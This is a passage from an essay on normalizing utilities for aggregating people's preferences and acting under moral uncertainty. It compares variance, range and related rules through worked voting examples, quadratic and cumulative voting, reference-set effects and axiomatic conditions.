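The two versions explain why Ann receives different weights under MD and variance. On the original scale, her mean absolute difference and mean squared difference are both 0.375, while Ben's are both 0.5. Multiplying Ann's utilities by 4/3 gives her and Ben equal chances of changing a decision. Multiplying them by √(4/3), about 1.15, is enough to equalize expected gains, because rescaling raises both her chance of success and the value of each success.

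Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to count expected gains, and so favour variance. But measuring gains requires a unit, which the normalization was supposed to supply. They therefore add a self-consistency condition, which requires us to measure a theory's gains on the same scale we use for its vote.

They remark that this does not sound like a strong constraint, but the result depends on it. Suppose we multiply a person's utilities by *a* when she votes and by *b* when we measure her gains. Her expected gain is then proportional to *ab* times her variance. Equalizing expected gains across people fixes only the product *ab*, so we need self-consistency, which sets *a* = *b*, to fix *a*. If we measured gains on the zero-one scale instead, *b* would be 1 for Ann, Ben and Cal, and each person's *a* would be proportional to 1 divided by the variance. Ann's utilities would then count 1.33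 times as much as Ben's, as they do under MD.

Whether to accept self-consistency depends on the purpose of normalizing. Someone who believes that normalized utilities show how preferences really compare has good reason to use the same scale for sharing influence and for measuring benefits. Someone who treats the scale as a convention for sharing influence needs a further argument before using it to measure benefits.

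### What the theorem assumes

The full theorem covers many decisions with different option sets. It rests on assumptions about two probability distributions, one over the combined scores of the options and one over which option sets come up.

The smoothness assumption requires the distribution of scores to have no jumps, so that the derivatives exist. For example, if everybody else were certain to be indifferent, even the smallest share of weight would decide the outcome, and the chance of changing it would jump from 0 to 1 as soon as *p* was positive. The boundedness assumption keeps the average effect over infinitely many possible decisions finite. It also ensures that we get the same answer whether we take the derivative or the average first.

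The remaining three are ignorance assumptions:

1. Relabelling the options does not change the probabilities of the scores.
2. The scores have a positive probability density almost everywhere, so close contests can occur.
3. The chance that an option appears in a decision does not depend on which other options appear.

The first of these gives every pair the same factor *h*, and the third lets the proof weight each pair by the two options' separate probabilities of appearing. The proof also assumes that the size of an option set is unrelated to which options it contains. This assumption does not affect the conclusion if every option is equally likely to appear, but otherwise the conclusion is generally only approximate.

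The theorem covers only the first small amount of weight, added when the other preferences are unknown. It does not establish equal influence once the weights are large and the other preferences are known. For example, a theory with a credence slightly below 1 may already determine every decision, in which case raising its credence further does not increase its influence.

### When voters agree or options come in menus

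The first ignorance assumption fails if correlations between people's preferences make some contests closer than others. Suppose people's opinions about pets vary independently, but most people share an opinion about taxes. Contests about pets are then often close, while those about taxes are lopsided.

Suppose the lead in each contest follows a bell curve, centred on zero for pets and two standard deviations away from zero for taxes. The density at zero is then 7.4 times as high for pets. If two people's utilities have the same variance, but one person cares only about pets and the other only about taxes, the first has 7.4 times the expected gain from a little extra weight. We would have to multiply the second person's utilities by 2.7 to equalize expected gains, or by 7.4 to equalize the chances of changing a decision. The correction is the same whether or not the second person agrees with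 the majority about taxes, because only the closeness of the contest matters.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal join a large group in which the only close contest is ever between A and B. Their utilities for C and D then don't affect their influence, so equal influence requires each of them to have the same distance between their utilities for A and B. Cal's distance is 0.05, so we multiply his utilities by 20 to make it 1. He and Ben then outweigh Ann, and the three of them together favour B, whereas variance normalization over all four options favours A.

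In two-tier voting, where constituencies send representatives to an assembly, the best voting weights also depend on whether citizens' preferences are independent. *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter* reports simulations in which weighting each constituency in proportion to the square root of its population maximizes total welfare when all citizens' ideal policies are independent and identically distributed. Weights proportional to population perform better when citizens are risk-neutral and preferences within constituencies are correlated strongly enough. A rule derived by assuming independence may therefore be wrong for real voters.

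Dependence between options causes a different problem. Suppose A appears only with D, and B only with C, and each pair comes up half the time. Eli values A at 0, D at 0.1, C at 0.9 and B at 1. His standard deviation over all four options is 0.453, close to Ann's 0.433, so variance normalization gives them nearly equal weights. But most of Eli's variance comes from differences between options he never chooses between. Each of his decisions has only 0.1 at stake, while half of Ann's have a full unit. If close contests are equally common in both pairs, Ann's expected gain from a little extra weight is about 55 times Eli's.

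We can avoid this by calculating the variance within each menu and then averaging. Ann's average variance is 0.125 and Eli's is 0.0025, so his utilities get about seven times the weight of hers, and their expected gains become equal. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord define broad variance normalization this way, as equalizing the expected variance across option sets. The theorem instead pools pairs of options by how often each appears, so it has to assume that they appear independently.

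### Honest and strategic ballots

Cotton-Barratt argued for variance normalization earlier, in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). Demski cites that paper in *Comparing Utilities* and adds that variance normalization is strategy-proof if voters agree on how probable the outcomes are, which means that nobody gains by misstating their preferences.

This property follows from the voting-power calculation. Suppose Cal submits a ballot *v* that may differ from his true utilities *u*. His chance of changing a decision between *x* and *y* is proportional to *v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*), and his gain from changing it is *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*). The product of these two differences, averaged over all pairs, is twice the covariance of *v* and *u*. If every ballot must have the same variance, the covariance is largest when *v* is proportional to *u*, so an honest ballot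 is best.

Under range normalization, Cal does better by exaggerating. His best ballot gives 1 to every option above his average and 0 to every option below it. His average is 0.4875, so he would give 1 to B and D and 0 to A and C, exaggerating his slight preference for B over A. Under variance normalization, that ballot, once rescaled, would give him an expected gain 26% smaller than an honest ballot would. MADAM and MD also reward exaggeration. Under MADAM, a voter does best by putting all her weight on the single option furthest from her average. Under MD, her best ballot has only two distinct values.

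This reasoning requires Cal to think that every pair is equally likely to be close. According to Demski, the voting theorist Jameson Quinn warns that in practice voters have different beliefs about outcomes, and that variance normalization then encourages particularly bad strategic voting. Demski did not follow Quinn's full justification, but came away thinking that range normalization was probably better in practice.

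A short calculation supports the worry. A voter who knows that only two of *n* options can win will place them at opposite ends of his ballot and everything else in the middle. With the variance fixed, the gap between those two can be √*n* times the typical (root-mean-square) gap on an honest ballot, or twice as large with four options and ten times as large with a hundred. On a zero-one ballot, no gap can exceed 1, however many options there are.

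### Axioms for range and for standard scores

Range normalization also has an axiomatic defence. Economists call the sum of zero-one utilities relative utilitarianism, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens axiomatized it in 1999. In *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) extends the approach to people with different beliefs and proves that adding zero-one utilities and averaging beliefs is the only method that responds positively to each person's preferences and ignores preferences over redundant actions. Roughly, an action is redundant if the other actions already offer everyone an equivalent. Variance normalization violates this second requirement. If we list A twice in the example, Ann's and Ben's standard deviations both become 0.490 and Cal's becomes 0.317. The totals are then 3.46 for A and 3.62 for B, so duplicating the winner makes it lose. Everyone's best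 and worst options stay the same, so range normalization gives the same result. A supporter of variance can split A's weight between the two copies, but first needs a way to recognize them as copies.

Variance-normalized utilities with a mean of zero are what statisticians call z-scores or standard scores. Statisticians often use them to compare quantities from different populations, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention this as an attraction. But the theory of standard scores does not favour variance over its rivals. With Valentino Dardanoni, D'Agostino and Ghiselli Ricci (2017), in *How to standardize (if you must)*, studied the problem of comparing, say, a mathematician's publication count with a physicist's. They impose four conditions on a method that converts raw values into standardized ones:

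1. Every standardized group has the same values of the chosen statistics, such as a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Where two groups already agree on those statistics, a higher raw value gets a higher standardized value, whichever group it comes from.
3. The method leaves a group unchanged if it is already in standard form.
4. A larger gap between two raw values in a group stays larger after standardizing.

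They consider statistics that scale with the data and, when we add a constant to every value, either shift by that constant, like the mean, or stay the same, like the standard deviation. A method that meets the four conditions can use at most two independent statistics of these kinds. If it uses two, it must subtract one that shifts with the data and divide by a measure of spread. Z-scores fit this form, but so does subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range.

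All six rules from the previous section fit this form, including max-mean and mean-min, which treat mirror-image preferences unequally. D'Agostino and Ghiselli Ricci leave the choice of statistics to the user. The familiarity of z-scores is therefore no further reason to think that people with equal variance have equal influence.

### Equal influence in each decision can leave everyone worse off

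Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a different objection, which applies to variance normalization and several other ways of acting under moral uncertainty without comparing theories' units. He mainly targets the policy of always following the theory one has most credence in. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories and expects to learn something that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. If the news favours the first theory, she will have two options. One is worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and the second is worth 4 on both. If the news favours the second theory, she will face the same choice with the theories' roles reversed.

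Following the favoured theory means taking the 5 each time. Before the news arrives, the expected value of that plan on either theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking the 4 has an expected value of 4 on both. She can therefore know in advance that following the favoured theory is the worse plan according to every theory she takes seriously. She needs no common unit to see this, because she compares the two plans separately on each theory's own scale.

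Narrow variance normalization leads to the same mistake. With two options, it makes the favoured theory's one-unit gain and the other theory's three-unit loss the same size, so the person follows the theory with the higher credence. Each theory has influence in proportion to its credence in every decision, yet both theories rate the results as worse than if each decision had gone to the theory with more at stake. Broad variance normalization avoids the mistake in this case. Both theories have the same variance across the two decisions together, so the three-unit loss still counts for three times as much as the one-unit gain, and the person takes the 4 each time.

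## Concentrated and diffuse stakes

For someone who cares about one thing rather than a little about everything, the choice between variance and range normalization matters a great deal, but which rule favours her depends on what the thing is. If she cares only about a small group of outcomes, such as the few in which she gets a particular job, variance normalization gives her more weight than range normalization does. If she cares only about one issue among many, such as whether her town builds a library, and half of all possible outcomes settle it her way, variance normalization gives her less weight.

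### Caring about a few outcomes

Suppose Fay cares only whether the outcome falls in a certain group, which makes up a share *p* of the options. We give her utility 1 inside the group and 0 outside it, so her mean is *p*. Her variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

If two options are drawn at random, the probability that one is in the group and the other is not is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so this is her mean absolute difference. Her median is 0 if the group covers less than half the options and 1 if it covers more, so her mean deviation from the median is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Dividing her utility gap by either measure gives the gap's size after that normalization.

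| Rule | Gap | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 2 | 10.05 | 100 |
| MD | 1/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) | 2 | 50.5 | 5,000.5 |
| MADAM | 1/min(*p*, 1 − *p*) | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |

Suppose *p* is 0.01, and an option Fay wants is competing with one she does not want. Her opponents each care about a group that covers half the options. It takes two of them to outweigh her under range normalization, six under variance, 26 under MD and 51 under MADAM.

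The gap grows because Fay rarely has anything at stake. She has a stake in only 1.98% of random pairs of options, those that divide her group from the rest, while each of her opponents has a stake in 50%. Range normalization ignores this frequency. MD compensates for it fully by holding the frequency times the gap at 1 for everybody. Variance holds the frequency times the square of the gap at 2, so the gap grows more slowly as the group shrinks. In the voting-power argument, the first product measures the chance of changing a decision, and the second measures the expected gain from doing so.

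### Caring about one issue

Now suppose that every outcome settles *k* separate yes-or-no issues, and that all 2ᵏ combinations count equally in the reference set. A person's weight on an issue is what she gains if it goes her way, and her utility for an outcome is the sum of her weights on the issues she wins. Each issue goes her way in half the outcomes, independently of the others, so an issue with weight *w* adds *w*²/4 to her variance. She wins every issue in her best outcome and none in her worst, so her range is the sum of her weights. Equalizing variance therefore gives everyone the same sum of squared weights, while equalizing range gives everyone the same sum of weights.

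In an example with 25 issues, units are chosen so that each person's squared weights sum to 1 under variance normalization and their weights sum to 1 under range normalization. Gita cares only about the library, so her weight on it is 1 under both rules. Hugo cares equally about all 25 issues, so his weight on each is 0.2 under variance normalization (25 × 0.2² = 1) and 0.04 under range normalization (25 × 0.04 = 1). If people like Hugo oppose the library, five of them tie with Gita under variance normalization and six defeat her. Under range normalization, it takes 25 to tie with her and 26 to win.

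MD and MADAM treat Hugo much as variance does. The table keeps Gita's weight at 1 under every rule.

| Rule | Hugo's weight per issue | Opponents like Hugo needed to defeat Gita |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.04 | 26 |
| MD | 0.178 | 6 |
| Variance | 0.2 | 6 |
| MADAM | 0.248 | 5 |

The same three rules differed by a factor of ten for Fay, with *p* at 0.01. They nearly agree about Hugo because the distribution of his utilities is close to a bell curve. He wins between 8 and 17 issues in about 96% of outcomes. The spread of such a curve grows with the square root of the number of issues, *k*, on all three measures, while the distance from winning nothing to winning everything grows with *k*.

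Variance normalization helps Fay and hurts Gita, even though both care about only one thing. It hurts Gita because she gets what she wants in half the outcomes, which makes her utility function bipolar. Hugo's is closer to the outlier function, since his best and worst outcomes are only two out of 33.5 million.

A person's stakes can also be concentrated, as Fay's are, but across all the issues at once. Ivy wants one exact package of 25 decisions and is indifferent among the rest. On the scale where Gita's gap is 1, variance normalization gives Ivy a gap of about 2,900, and MADAM gives her nearly 17 million. According to the voting-power argument, this is acceptable because a random contest almost never involves her package. But if the package does reach a final vote, Ivy alone outweighs thousands of people with gaps like Gita's. Anyone who finds this unfair has a reason to prefer range normalization,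 or to doubt that we should average influence over contests that will never take place.

### Quadratic and cumulative voting

Existing voting rules already use both fixed sums. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (Wellings et al., 2023) describes cumulative voting, in which each voter distributes a fixed number of points over the options. This fixes the sum of a voter's weights, as range normalization does. In quadratic voting, the number of credits a voter uses on an issue is the square of the number of votes they cast on it. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox et al., 2024) gives the example of a ballot with 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third, which uses 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits. If every voter has the same budget of credits, quadratic voting fixes the sum of squared votes.

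The idea goes back to Hylland and Zeckhauser's *A Mechanism for Selecting Public Goods When Preferences Must Be Elicited* (1980), which proposed giving each citizen a stock of "influence points" to divide among public goods. A citizen's votes on a good equal the square root of the points she spends on it.

Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, work out how a voter should spend such a budget on several referendums. They assume that votes are divisible and that each extra vote raises the chance of winning by the same amount, on every issue. If *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ are the voter's weights and her budget is 1, her best number of votes on issue *j* is

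*w*ⱼ / √(*w*₁² + … + *w*ₖ²).

This is her weight after variance normalization, so Gita would cast 1 vote on the library and Hugo 0.2. Casella and Sanchez consider constant impact a strong assumption that is unlikely to hold in general.

No similar result links cumulative voting to range normalization. If each vote uses one point, however many a voter casts, and every issue offers the same chance of making a difference, she does best to put all her points on the issue she cares about most. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) calls this "plumping". Hugo would give 0.04 to each issue only if he cared about them exactly equally or chose to vote honestly. Otherwise, he would put his whole weight on his favourite, even if he favoured it only slightly, and the ballots would no longer show how diffuse his concerns are.

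Ordinary referendums, with one vote per person on each issue, give Hugo more weight than quadratic or cumulative voting does. He has a full vote on each of the 25 issues, while Gita has only one vote she cares about, so two people like Hugo defeat her. Hugo's weight per issue is 1 in ordinary referendums, 0.2 under quadratic voting and 0.04 under cumulative voting.

Quadratic voting also works when people vote on whole outcomes instead of separate issues, the version Georgescu and colleagues formalize. Votes that a person gives equally to every outcome use up credits and change nothing, so her best ballot has an average of zero. Its variance is then the budget divided by the number of outcomes, which is the same for everybody. With 100 outcomes and 100 credits, Fay would cast about 9.95 votes for the one she wants and 0.1 against each of the others, a gap of 10.05, as in the first table.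 Georgescu and colleagues allow only whole votes, so she would need a larger budget to come close to these proportions.

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) tried a simplified quadratic scheme on 313 Californians, using four propositions then under consideration for the state ballot. Each person could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, with at most one vote per proposition. Choosing the single vote therefore halved a voter's total weight. Even so, 40% chose it. Given the importance voters had assigned to the propositions, the theory recommended it for only 24%. Voters seem to concentrate their votes more than variance normalization would.

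Casella and Sanchez had measured welfare by asking everyone to divide 100 points among the propositions by importance. A fixed total of points is range normalization over issues, so their scale differs from the one that quadratic voting implies. Suppose one person gives all 100 points to a proposition, and three opponents each give it 25. She wins on points by 100 to 75 but loses the quadratic vote by 2 to 3, even if everyone votes optimally according to the theory.

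The mismatch did little harm in simulated elections that resampled the participants. Quadratic voting captured on average 98% of the welfare available above random decisions, compared with 94% for majority voting, though the difference was not statistically significant. The test provides little evidence about whether people's concerns carry equal total weight, because the 100-point budget assumes that they do.

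### A vital need

Suppose instead that Gita's one issue is whether the town keeps its dialysis unit, without which she will die. Six people like Hugo would each slightly prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Range normalization looks much better in this case, because the unit would stay open by 1 to 0.24, whereas it would close under variance normalization by 1.2 to 1.

Range's advantage shrinks if Gita also has minor preferences, such as ordinary opinions about parking and street lights. Say the dialysis unit matters 100 times as much to her as each of the other 24 issues. Range penalizes her for the minor preferences, which use up part of a fixed total and reduce her weight on the unit from 1 to 0.81. Under variance, her weight falls only to 0.999, because small numbers almost vanish when squared. Range still protects her more, since closing the unit now takes 21 opponents like Hugo, against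 five under variance.

The result also depends on how often outcomes in the reference set meet Gita's need. So far the unit has stayed open in half the outcomes. If it stays open in only 1% of them, and Gita again cares about nothing else, variance normalization multiplies her weight by five, even though her need is no greater and only the choice of reference measure has changed. It then takes 25 people like Hugo to defeat her, which is almost as much protection as range normalization gives.

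Neither rule takes into account that Gita's life is at stake. Every number in this example would be the same if her one concern were the colour of the town hall doors.

### A trifling preference at full size

Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, describe a town voting on a park. A minority of 10,000 people value it at $100 each, and a majority of 11,000 would pay $2 each to avoid it. Majority rule rejects the park, although building it would produce a net benefit of $978,000.

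If the reference set contains only "park" and "no park", normalization doesn't help, because it gives everyone the same gap between the two options. The park then loses 11,000 to 10,000.

Adding more issues to the reference set may fix this. If everybody in the town also has $100 at stake on one other issue, variance normalization lowers each opponent's weight on the park to 0.02 and each supporter's to 0.71, so the park wins by about 7,071 to 220.

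Suppose instead that there are 25 issues, and that on each one the opponents have $2 at stake and the supporters have $100. Under variance normalization, everyone has a weight of 0.2 on the park, and it loses by 2,200 to 2,000. Under range normalization the weights are 0.04, and it loses by 440 to 400. A wider reference set can reveal only how much someone cares about the park compared with other things, so it can't reveal that the opponents care little about all 25 issues.

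Posner and Weyl propose charging real money for votes and returning the proceeds to the voters in equal shares. They begin with a simpler scheme in which every vote costs $1. In their example, a voter called Pro would gain $1,000 from a project, another called Con would lose $50, and each vote changes the project's chance of approval by one percentage point. A vote is worth $10 to Pro but 50 cents to Con, so Con won't pay $1 for one. The project then goes ahead even if there are more than twenty people like Con, who together lose more than Pro gains.

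If *v* votes cost *v*² dollars instead, a voter buys votes until the marginal cost, 2*v*, equals what a vote is worth to her. If fractional votes are allowed, Pro buys 5 votes and each Con buys a quarter of a vote. Twenty-one people like Con now cast 5.25 votes together and stop the project. Each voter buys votes in proportion to the dollars she has at stake, so a voter with a weak preference has little influence.

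Georgescu and colleagues point out that when votes cost money, an almost indifferent person may prefer not to vote at all. A fixed budget of credits removes this check, because leftover credits are worth nothing to her. She may as well spend them all, which gives her slight preferences the full weight of her budget.

Georgescu and colleagues nevertheless argue that fixed credits protect minorities better than money does, because wealth no longer buys influence. This is an advantage if the majority is rich, but it doesn't help the park's supporters when the majority cares little about anything, because those voters still have as many credits to spend as everyone else. If votes cost money, the opponents' spending would show how little they care, but a rich person with a weak preference could also buy more votes than a poor person with an urgent need.

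### Is equal say meant to track intensity?

A defender of variance normalization can reply that a person who cares little about everything has the same right to a share in decisions as a person who cares a great deal, so equal say is not meant to track the strength of people's preferences. Majority voting does not track it either, and few people think a citizen should lose part of her vote because she is calm about politics.

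The reply fails if the normalization is supposed to describe how people's utilities really compare, since the park's opponents do have less at stake. The reply is more convincing as a principle of fairness, but it does not explain why the dialysis patient should have no more influence than somebody with strong views about doors. Hylland and Zeckhauser treat this as a separate question. In their scheme, each person's budget reflects her claim to influence, which rests on ethical or other grounds outside the model, and equal budgets are a special case. Because votes are the square root of points, a patient with four times the usual budget would cast twice as many votes on every issue. But to justify the larger budget, somebody has to judge that her need is greater than other people's, and variance normalization was meant to avoid such comparisons.

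The reply is weaker for ethical theories than for people, because a citizen who cares little about politics can still complain if she loses her vote, whereas a theory can't be treated unfairly. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider the objection that fairness is owed to people and not to theories, so if a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, we should represent it as having low stakes.

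Equal say has a more modest defence where nobody can measure absolute intensity. In 1956 the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that a minority should be able to defeat a majority if, and only if, the minority cares intensely and the majority is indifferent. He doubted that any voting rule could achieve this, partly because intensity is hard to observe. Variance normalization needs only relative intensities, which each person's choices can reveal. It lets the park's supporters win when their opponents care more about something else, but not when their opponents care little about anything.

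## The choice of reference set

Variance normalization measures how much a person cares about a choice relative to everything else in the reference set, so the result depends on which options the set contains. For Ann, Ben and Cal, the reference set has so far been the four available options, weighted equally. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the winner.

### Adding or copying an option

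Suppose a fifth option, E, is worth −3 to Ann and 0 to Ben and Cal. Nobody would choose it over D, which is as good for Ben and better for the other two. The table compares the results of adding E to the list with those of the earlier case, in which A is listed twice.

| Reference set | Ann's divisor | Ben's divisor | Cal's divisor | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.433 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 3.58 | 3.41 | A |
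| With E | 1.356 | 0.490 | 0.372 | 1.95 | 3.39 | B |
| With a second A | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.317 | 3.46 | 3.62 | B |

Ann still prefers A to B as much as before, but E is so bad for her that the gap between A and B is now a smaller part of her total spread. Her divisor triples, so A's normalized value for her falls from 2.31 to 0.74. Ben's and Cal's divisors hardly change. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding or removing an unchosen option leaves the choice among the others unchanged.

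The second copy of A works differently. Ann originally received more weight than Ben because she liked one option in four and he liked two. With two copies of A, each of them likes two options in five, so their divisors are equal, their preferences cancel out, and Cal's slight preference for B decides the outcome.

The other rules are no less sensitive to which options are listed. All six choose B when E is added or when A appears twice. Range normalization already chose B, and copies never affect it, but an extreme option can. If E were worth −3 to Ben and 0 to Ann and Cal, Ben's range would grow from 1 to 4, and A would beat B by 1.45 to 0.75. The same kind of sensitivity arises when a disaster option is added to a simulated trolley problem, and decision analysts who add up scores on several criteria call it rank reversal.

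We could give E less weight than the other options. Under range normalization this makes no difference, because E fixes the bottom of Ann's scale however little weight it has. Under variance normalization it helps, but if the other four options share the remaining weight equally, A wins only when E has less than about 0.3%.

### Rescaling for each decision

Narrow rules, which rescale utilities within each decision, can also change the winner when options are removed. Suppose C and D are withdrawn, leaving only A and B. A narrow rule then rescales Cal's 0.05 preference for B to the same size as Ann's full-unit preference for A. Ben and Cal outvote Ann, and B wins, although narrow variance normalization chose A from the full list.

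Changes of this kind can together produce a cycle. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves this for every narrow rule, using an example with three ethical theories and three options.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, all that is left of a theory after rescaling is which option it prefers. Every narrow rule therefore gives each theory the same gap between the two options and follows whichever side has more credence:

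- Between A and B, theories R and T prefer B, so B wins with 0.7 against 0.3.
- Between B and C, theories R and S prefer C, so C wins with 0.7 against 0.3.
- Between C and A, theories S and T prefer A, so A wins with 0.6 against 0.4.

The person therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

A broad rule would instead fix one scale over all three options. Each theory assigns the numbers 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so all six rules give the three theories equal divisors and we can use the numbers as they stand. Option A has an expected score of 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9, B has 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0, and C has 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. C therefore beats B, and B beats A, whichever options are available. S and T, which together have more credence than R, still rank A above C, but C scores two units higher than A under R and only one unit lower under each of S and T. C wins because the fixed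 scale preserves the sizes of these differences, which a narrow rule discards.

### Is a cycle a serious fault?

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord regard the cycle as a reason to prefer broad rules, though not a decisive one. MacAskill and Ord tentatively favoured narrow rules in *Moral Uncertainty*, written with Bykvist and also published in 2020.

The book illustrates the problem using the example of a manager who is unsure which of three moral views should guide a hiring decision. His credences in them are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the views rank the applicants in the same rotating pattern as R, S and T. Under a narrow rule, he should hire applicant C. If applicant A withdraws, he should hire B instead, even though he was not going to hire A.

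Somebody might exploit this manager with a money pump, charging him a little for each switch around the cycle. The book replies that money pump arguments are doubtful, and cites Arif Ahmed's argument that people with cyclical preferences can avoid exploitation. A violation of this kind also invites tactical voting, but the book points out that an ethical theory cannot misreport its ranking. This second reply does not work when the rule adds up people's preferences, because people can misreport them.

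Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord put more weight on another argument for broad rules, which is that some decisions matter more according to some theories than others. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a major one for a Kantian, and a narrow rule cannot represent the difference. The same is true of people. Cal, for example, cares much less about the choice between A and B than about the choice between C and D.

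*Moral Uncertainty* answers that if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about which of them has more at stake in a decision. That is correct, but each theory can still compare the stakes of two decisions on its own scale, and a narrow rule ignores those comparisons too. Gustafsson's example of the two plans uses only comparisons of this kind to show that a narrow rule can leave every theory worse off by its own standards.

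### Can anybody compute a broad scale?

The main attraction of narrow rules is that people can use them. To apply a broad rule, a person has to know roughly where her options lie among all the options she could ever have faced, and *Moral Uncertainty* doubts that anyone knows this. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept the difficulty but say that they are offering a criterion of what it is right to do, and that the procedure people should follow is a separate question.

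This defence suits someone who thinks normalization describes how theories or people really compare, because a true description may be hard to discover. It is less suitable for someone who wants a convention for reaching agreement, because Ann, Ben and Cal cannot settle a dispute with a scale that none of them can work out.

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that searching the whole space of possible actions is often impractical, and suggests that some form of variance would be the easiest statistic to estimate from a sample. To find a range, we would have to find the extremes. But rare extremes affect the variance too. Giving E 1% of the weight is enough to make B win, yet 37% of random samples of 100 options would not contain E.

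### Equal weights

The simplest reference measure gives every option the same weight, but its results depend on how finely we divide the options. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example in which two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. If we split the last option into two versions that don't differ in any way that matters, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory now needs a larger divisor than the first.

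Such splits are easy to find. In another of the book's examples, a runaway train is heading for five people, and a person can flick a switch to divert it, so that it kills one person instead. Under the Borda rule, she should flick the switch, but if she learns that it can go either left or right, she should do nothing.

The book's solution is to compare the space of possibilities to a shape in which each option is a region, weighted by its area. Cutting a region in two divides its area between the pieces, so the variance stays the same. If each copy of A gets one-eighth of the weight and the other three options keep a quarter each, A beats B by 3.58 to 3.41, as it did originally.

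This fixes the problem of copies, but we still have to decide how to measure area. Suppose a town will build a square park with sides of up to one kilometre. Lea's utility is proportional to the length of a side, while Mo's is proportional to the park's area. If we give equal weight to equal intervals of length, Lea's utilities count 1.03 times as much as Mo's after variance normalization. If we give equal weight to equal intervals of area, they count 1.22 times as much. Nothing in Lea's or Mo's preferences favours one measure over the other.

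### Armstrong's axioms

Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, looked for conditions weaker than full independence of irrelevant alternatives. He held that full independence clashes with the requirement that the labels of the options make no difference. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* sets out four conditions that separate the rules:

1. *Reflection*: turning a utility function upside down turns its normalized version upside down and changes nothing else.
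2. *Cloning indifference*: if two options are equally good on every utility function, removing one of them has no effect.
3. *Weak irrelevance*: suppose somebody will make one of two observations before acting, and no utility function cares which. Making one of them impossible then has no effect.
4. *Strong irrelevance*: the same holds when she might also make some other observation that does matter.

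Armstrong's options are policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. The table shows which conditions each rule satisfies when every policy has equal weight. His comparison leaves out MADAM, but a short calculation shows that MADAM behaves like MD.

| Rule | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | yes | yes |
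| Mean-min | no | no | yes | yes |
| Max-mean | no | no | yes | yes |
| Variance | yes | no | yes | no |
| MD | yes | no | no | no |
| MADAM | yes | no | no | no |

Variance fails the last condition in the following example. A town is equally likely to face a flood or a fire and has to plan for both, with two possible responses to each. Jon cares only about the flood and Kim only about the fire, and each gains 1 from getting the response he or she prefers. Each has an expected utility of 0.5 under two of the four possible plans and 0 under the other two, so both have a standard deviation of 0.25.

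Suppose the report of a fire is equally likely to arrive in red or blue ink. Nobody cares about the ink, but a plan can now prescribe a different response for each colour, so there are eight plans. Kim gets what she wants for both colours in two plans, for one colour in four, and for neither in two. Her standard deviation falls to 0.177, so her weight rises by 41%, while Jon's stays the same. With 100 equally likely shades of ink, her weight would be ten times its original size.

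Variance passes the weaker condition because everyone's standard deviation would shrink by the same factor if the ink could vary in every case the town might face. MD and MADAM fail even that condition because they shrink by different factors for different shapes of utility function. Range passes both conditions because Kim's best plan is still worth 0.5 and her worst is still worth 0.

Armstrong considers this a big worry. The world is full of details like the ink, and if they affect the scale, we cannot ignore them and concentrate on what matters. He finds it surprising that range normalization, which he calls the "dumbest" of the rules, has the best formal properties.

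However, none of the axioms covers the problem that began this section, an option like E that somebody cares about but nobody would choose. Range normalization is no better protected against such options than variance normalization. E multiplies Ann's divisor by 4 under range and by 3.1 under variance. The problem is smaller in Armstrong's own setting, where the range covers the expected utilities of policies that the agent can actually follow rather than every conceivable outcome. A disaster that she could bring about only with a small probability therefore has a small effect.

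We can also avoid the ink problem by normalizing over outcomes instead of policies, as one of his commenters prefers. A measure over outcomes can divide the weight of "fire, with the response Kim wants" between red and blue ink without changing her variance.

### A prior over decisions

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose weighting decisions by a person's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence. They do not adopt Sepielli's suggestion of pooling all conceivable options, partly because some theories value an option differently depending on the alternatives. For example, a theory might permit saving one person when the only alternative is to save nobody, but forbid it when the agent could save two people with no greater sacrifice.

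A fundamental prior never changes, so it gives a stable scale. The proposal to use one leaves open what the prior should be. On a subjective view of probability, the prior is a fact about the person's psychology, while on an objective view there are rational constraints on it.

People may have different priors, and the result can depend on whose prior is used. If Ann thinks E deserves 0.1% of the weight and Ben thinks it deserves 5%, A wins by Ann's measure and B wins by Ben's. Each of them would therefore benefit from insisting on the measure that suits them.

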